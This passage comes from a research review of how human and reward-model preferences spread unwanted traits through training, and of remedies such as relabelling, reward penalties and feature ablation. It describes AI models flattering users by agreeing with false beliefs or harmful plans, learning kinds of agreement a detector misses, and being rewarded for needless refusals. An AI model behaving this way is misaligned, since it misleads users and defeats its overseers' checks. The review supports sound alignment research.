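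Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile product of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, because the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. A reply, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, reports that it returned with a suitable learning rate and far more data, up to a million examples. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all the weights.

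These experiments also show how a comparison of trained models can miss a trait. One of Nief and colleagues' student models mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, which is close to the 8.9% for an untrained model. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, the probability of the word "cat" rose steadily during a training run, but the model did not name the animal in sampled answers for the first thousand steps. Developers should therefore test with the training prompt as well as others, and measure the probabilities of key words where possible.

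It also helps to compare both copies with the starting model. If a trait increases in both the filtered and the random copy, the cause is the generator's data or the training itself. If it increases only in the filtered copies across repeated runs, the cause is the filter, even if nobody can find the trait in the accepted answers.

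## What can be changed once an unwanted preference is found?

A developer who finds that raters favour an unwanted trait can change how the raters decide, edit the data they chose, correct the reward, mix other data in with the accepted answers, or prompt the finished model differently. There is some evidence for each approach, but most comes from reward models or simulated users, and little from models trained on answers that people accepted. Many of these remedies also risk making the data worse, because the trait they remove may carry information about quality.

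### Changing how people decide

People judge an answer differently once they know how it turned out. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people shopped with a chatbot's help. Each had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which items met it. They decided whether to buy and then rated the chatbot. Buyers next learned whether their item met the requirement, and participants rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then return the item.

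Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on feedback given before the outcome was known, and half used one trained on feedback given afterwards. In the table, a purchase is worth 1 if it was the cheapest suitable item, less if a cheaper item was also suitable, and −1 if it was unsuitable. Buying nothing is worth 0.

| Feedback used in training | First rating (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Average value of the decision | Regret rate |
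|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A filter using the first ratings could not have told the two chatbots apart, but the second ratings separated them clearly. The training feedback came from a language model playing the customer, though, so the experiment does not show what training on people's delayed ratings would do. Real outcomes also take time, and many answers, such as poems, have none. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the outcomes during training. They argue that errors in the simulation matter less than errors in a customer's expectations, because the chatbot's sales talk cannot influence the simulation.

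Giving people clearer criteria can also change their choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short routes taken by a vehicle on a grid, where each move subtracted a point, a coin added one and the goal added 50. Routes could be compared by the points collected or by the quality of the driving decisions. A route that picks up a coin while heading away from the goal can collect more points than another route even though its driving decisions are worse.

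The researchers tried showing participants the calculated scores, training them in one standard, and only rewording the question. Scores and training brought choices close to the intended standard, while rewording had a significant effect only in some cases. Showing the scores is impractical because it requires already knowing the right answer. When participants had to apply their training to a new task, one of the standards no longer affected their choices, possibly because the exercise was too tiring. Nobody in this experiment judged text, so a developer who replaces "Which answer is better?" with "Which answer contains fewer false statements?" would still need to test the change.

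Some rating screens already combine access to sources with more specific questions. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters skim the source document, highlight what they like and dislike in each answer, and give reasons before choosing. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes giving annotators reference notes and having them score factual support, safety and format separately before they compare the answers. With separate scores, a developer can accept answers for accuracy and ignore the style score. The scores may not be fully independent, though. The crowd workers who reported extra factual errors in irrelevant answers seem to have let one fault affect their judgement of others.

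Detailed scoring also takes longer and can be less reliable. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators took a median of 4.73 minutes to score with an expert-written checklist and 1.92 minutes to make a comparison. Yet the comparisons more accurately identified the answers the researchers had designed to be better. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, found that annotators agreed more closely when they compared two items than when they scored each one. The share of scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. A rule that accepts only top scores, like FeedME's, could therefore take far more answers from some raters than from others. Asking for two comparisons, one on accuracy and one on style, might avoid this problem while keeping the judgements separate.

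Help from a model can introduce a new bias. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that reading a model's arguments changed people's ratings of how plausible an answer was. Giving raters the source is probably safer than giving them a model's arguments for or against the answer.

Developers can also discard weak preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Choices first marked "slightly better" were less consistent, so the researchers tested models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better". Discarding weak preferences should remove many near-ties, where tone or familiar wording can decide the choice. It will not help if raters feel strongly about the unwanted trait, and it leaves less data.

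### Editing the data

A developer can prevent length from deciding a comparison by showing raters only candidates of similar length. This requires generating extra candidates and discarding those without a match, and it doesn't help if the generator always writes too much. Tone is harder to match. A developer could rewrite all the candidates in the same tone, have raters judge the rewrites, and train on the original version of each winner. Confidence would still increase if confident originals are more often correct, but not because raters liked how they sounded.

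A cap removes some accepted answers after the raters have chosen. In the earlier example, 150 of 395 accepted answers (38%) sounded confident, compared with 30% of the candidates. Randomly discarding 45 of the confident answers restores the share to 30%. The effect on accuracy depends on why raters accepted so many confident answers.

| Why raters accepted more confident answers | Wrong answers before the cap | Wrong answers after the cap |
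|---|---|---|
| Raters like the tone | 46.5% | 45.8% |
| The tone accompanies quality | 34.2% | 36.0% |
| The tone hides faults | 49.4% | 48.0% |

The cap makes the data slightly more accurate in two cases and less accurate in the third, where the confident answers were better than the rest. The share of confident answers is the same in all three cases, so a developer who checked only that share would not notice the difference in accuracy. If a confident tone hides faults, rechecking the confident answers would do more good than discarding them at random.

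Relabelling reverses choices that the developer considers wrong. Movva and colleagues used it on the preference against refusals they had found in LMArena's votes. They ranked the pairs by how strongly each showed this preference and swapped the winner and loser in the top 1,000. A reward model trained on the edited data scored 46.2% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, up from 8.9% before the edit, which was well below the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

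The experiment shows that a small, well-chosen set of labels can have a large effect. But the improved model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers did not use it to train a language model. The top-ranked refusals were mostly correct responses to toxic requests, but a developer who kept going down the list might start rewarding needless refusals. When the data contains only accepted answers, the equivalent edit is to replace the unsafe answer with the rejected refusal, which is possible only if the developer kept the refusal.

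The same edit changed the models' rankings. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the LMArena ratings with the reversed votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Another approach is to add examples that penalise the trait. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a particular trait and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They kept the original preference, so the reward model was trained on pairs in which the answer with the trait lost. They also mixed in ordinary Chatbot Arena examples to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

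On average, the share of test pairs on which the reward models disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test, hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list-like structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original models had favoured structure about as much as people did, and sycophancy less, so penalising these traits moved the models further from human preferences. A developer should therefore compare the filter with careful human judgements before adding such examples, and penalise only the traits the filter overvalues.

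A developer can also replace the user's judgment with one that considers other people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed such a method to reduce flattery in personal advice. A model identifies up to three people whom the user's actions might affect, then simulates whether the user and each of these people would accept or veto each of ten answers. Training favours answers that nobody vetoes over answers that someone vetoes. Across four models, endorsement of users' plans to cause harm fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. On general advice questions, the gap between how often the models and human advisers endorsed the user's actions narrowed from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points.

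The drawback is that a model's guesses about those people replace anything they actually said. Some trained models also began to answer as if they were one of the people in the story, describing hurt feelings as their own, and stopped only after another round of training.

### Correcting the reward

In reinforcement learning, the developer can leave the choices alone and subtract a penalty from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making sycophancy more common. For a prompt in which the user states a false belief, let $A$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it does not. The corrected reward is

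$$r_{\text{corr}} = r-\lambda A, \qquad \lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

As before, $\beta$ is the strength of selection, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights $e^{\beta r}$ of agreeing and correcting answers. The penalty divides the weight of every agreeing answer by $m_1/m_0$. This lowers their average weight to $m_0$, matching that of correcting answers, so training leaves their share unchanged from the base model. If $m_1/m_0$ is 1.5 and $\beta$ is 1, the penalty is about 0.41. If the reward already favours correction, the penalty is zero.

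The penalty does not change how agreeing answers rank against each other, or how correcting answers do. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the base model, the one trained with the penalty is closest to the model that ordinary training would have produced. The cap on confident answers follows the same logic. Keeping 105 of 150 confident answers multiplies their weight by 0.7, the ratio of the two acceptance rates (35% and 50%).

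The correction requires a reliable way to recognise both false beliefs and agreement with them. Agreement can be subtle, as when an answer mentions only the facts that suit the user, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn the kinds of agreement that the detector misses. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers propose a single average penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. Nobody has shown that the minimal version preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

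If the filter is a reward model, a developer can also change its internal workings. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) split a reward model's internal activity into separate features using sparse autoencoders, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues applied to differences between answers. They compared 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with headings, lists or bold type and the other in plain text. They picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting and, without retraining the model, set them to zero whenever it scored an answer.

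Stopping six reward models from using formatting as a shortcut changed how accurately they judged pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points when only the incorrect answer had formatting. It fell by 5.1 points when only the correct answer had formatting, since the shortcut had helped there, and by 1.0 point when both answers had the same formatting. Whether the change is an improvement therefore depends on how often formatting accompanies correct answers in the developer's own data.

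Less precise edits reduced accuracy much more. Subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the model's internal activity lowered overall accuracy from about 70% to between 48% and 60%. Features found in one reward model also worked less well in others. When Sun and colleagues applied them to Tulu, another of the six, its accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on pairs where formatting favoured the wrong answer, but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on pairs where it favoured the right one.

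### Changing the mixture or the prompt

If a developer repeats the training cycle, reference answers that bypass the filter can cancel its effect on a trait. In the confident-tone example, if these answers make up half of each training set and 22% of them sound confident, they bring the confident share back down from 38% to 30% in every round. To offset the filter, the reference answers have to contain less of the trait than the developer wants.

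Wei and colleagues used this idea to calculate the cheapest suitable mixture. They tested the method on their image generator, again with simulated users who initially preferred airplanes. They aimed to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of the output, and set the cost of collecting these images at 25 to 30 times that of airplane or car images.

| Reference images | Share of training data | Cost per round | Rarest of the four classes after 20 rounds |
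|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equally | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| All classes equally | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Chosen by the calculation | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the filter removes every frog from the generated images. If reference images are a third of the training data, frogs must make up about 24% of the reference images to reach 8% overall. The same applies to the other three classes, so nearly all of the reference images show one of the four. This mixture cost a third less than the evenly balanced mixture that also met the target.

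A developer could apply the same reasoning to text, but would need to measure the trait as reliably as one can count frogs. Suitable reference answers may be expensive, since people would have to write or check them. Mixing in reference answers also weakens everything the filter selects for, including quality.

Changing the prompt requires no training. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several answers and the probability of each, for example five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. They reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, which is a stock joke when the user asks for one joke but a varied list when the user asks for a range of jokes.

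In creative writing, this method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those produced by asking for one at a time, and raised human evaluation scores by 25.7%. It recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, and more capable models tended to benefit more. Asking for too many answers at once lowered their quality, so the experiments used small batches, such as five. Users can also ask for answers below a chosen probability to get less typical ones. The method's success does not show that typicality bias caused the narrowing, since the method could work whatever the cause.

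Verbalized sampling could also give raters more varied candidates. That would reveal preferences that don't show when the candidates are too similar, but it would also give the filter more variation to select from. If the raters still favour the most familiar answer, the next accepted set could be as narrow as the last.

### Which preferences are mistakes?

Removing a trait's influence can also remove information about quality. In *JudgmentBench*, annotators preferred the answer designed to be better 66.9% of the time, and adjusting for length would remove about two-thirds of that advantage over chance. The researchers warn against calling the effect of length a bias, because better answers may naturally be longer. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons by length, their reward model did barely better than chance.

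A developer can check whether a correction is worthwhile by having experts compare the answers it would remove or demote with the answers that would replace them. If the two sets are equally good, the trait was adding little. If the original answers are better, the developer should look for a way to remove the trait without losing the quality that comes with it, perhaps by rewriting good answers instead of discarding them.

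Calling a preference a mistake also means overruling the people who expressed it. This is easiest to defend when the raters would change their minds, as the shoppers did when they learned what they had bought, and harder when informed people disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two agreed about 71% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation and 0.35 on the arts. Some of this disagreement is carelessness, but much of the gap between subjects probably reflects taste, which more checking would not settle.

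Instead of overruling raters, a developer could ask them about their preferences, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did with moral dilemmas and films. It could tell raters that their choices favour confident answers and ask whether they meant that. Raters who only wanted correct answers could say so, and the developer would have their agreement to remove the effect of tone.

For differences in taste, personalising may be better than any single correction. An estimated 18% of annotators in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to lists. Training on everyone's choices would give them a format they dislike, and suppressing lists would do the same to the majority. Movva and colleagues found that annotators varied almost twice as much on this preference as on any other measured.

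The researchers personalised their predictions on this feature only. With 16 conversations from each annotator, this improved their measure of predictive accuracy by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but it comes from a single preference. Choosing conversations with a clear contrast between paragraphs and lists achieved the same gain with less data. The developer also decides which features to personalise, so a model can adapt its layout to each user without also personalising its political content.

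That choice matters because some individual preferences are more harmful to cater to than others. Writing in paragraphs for a user who prefers them harms nobody, but agreeing with a user who believes that muscle turns into fat leaves them misinformed, even if they like the answer.
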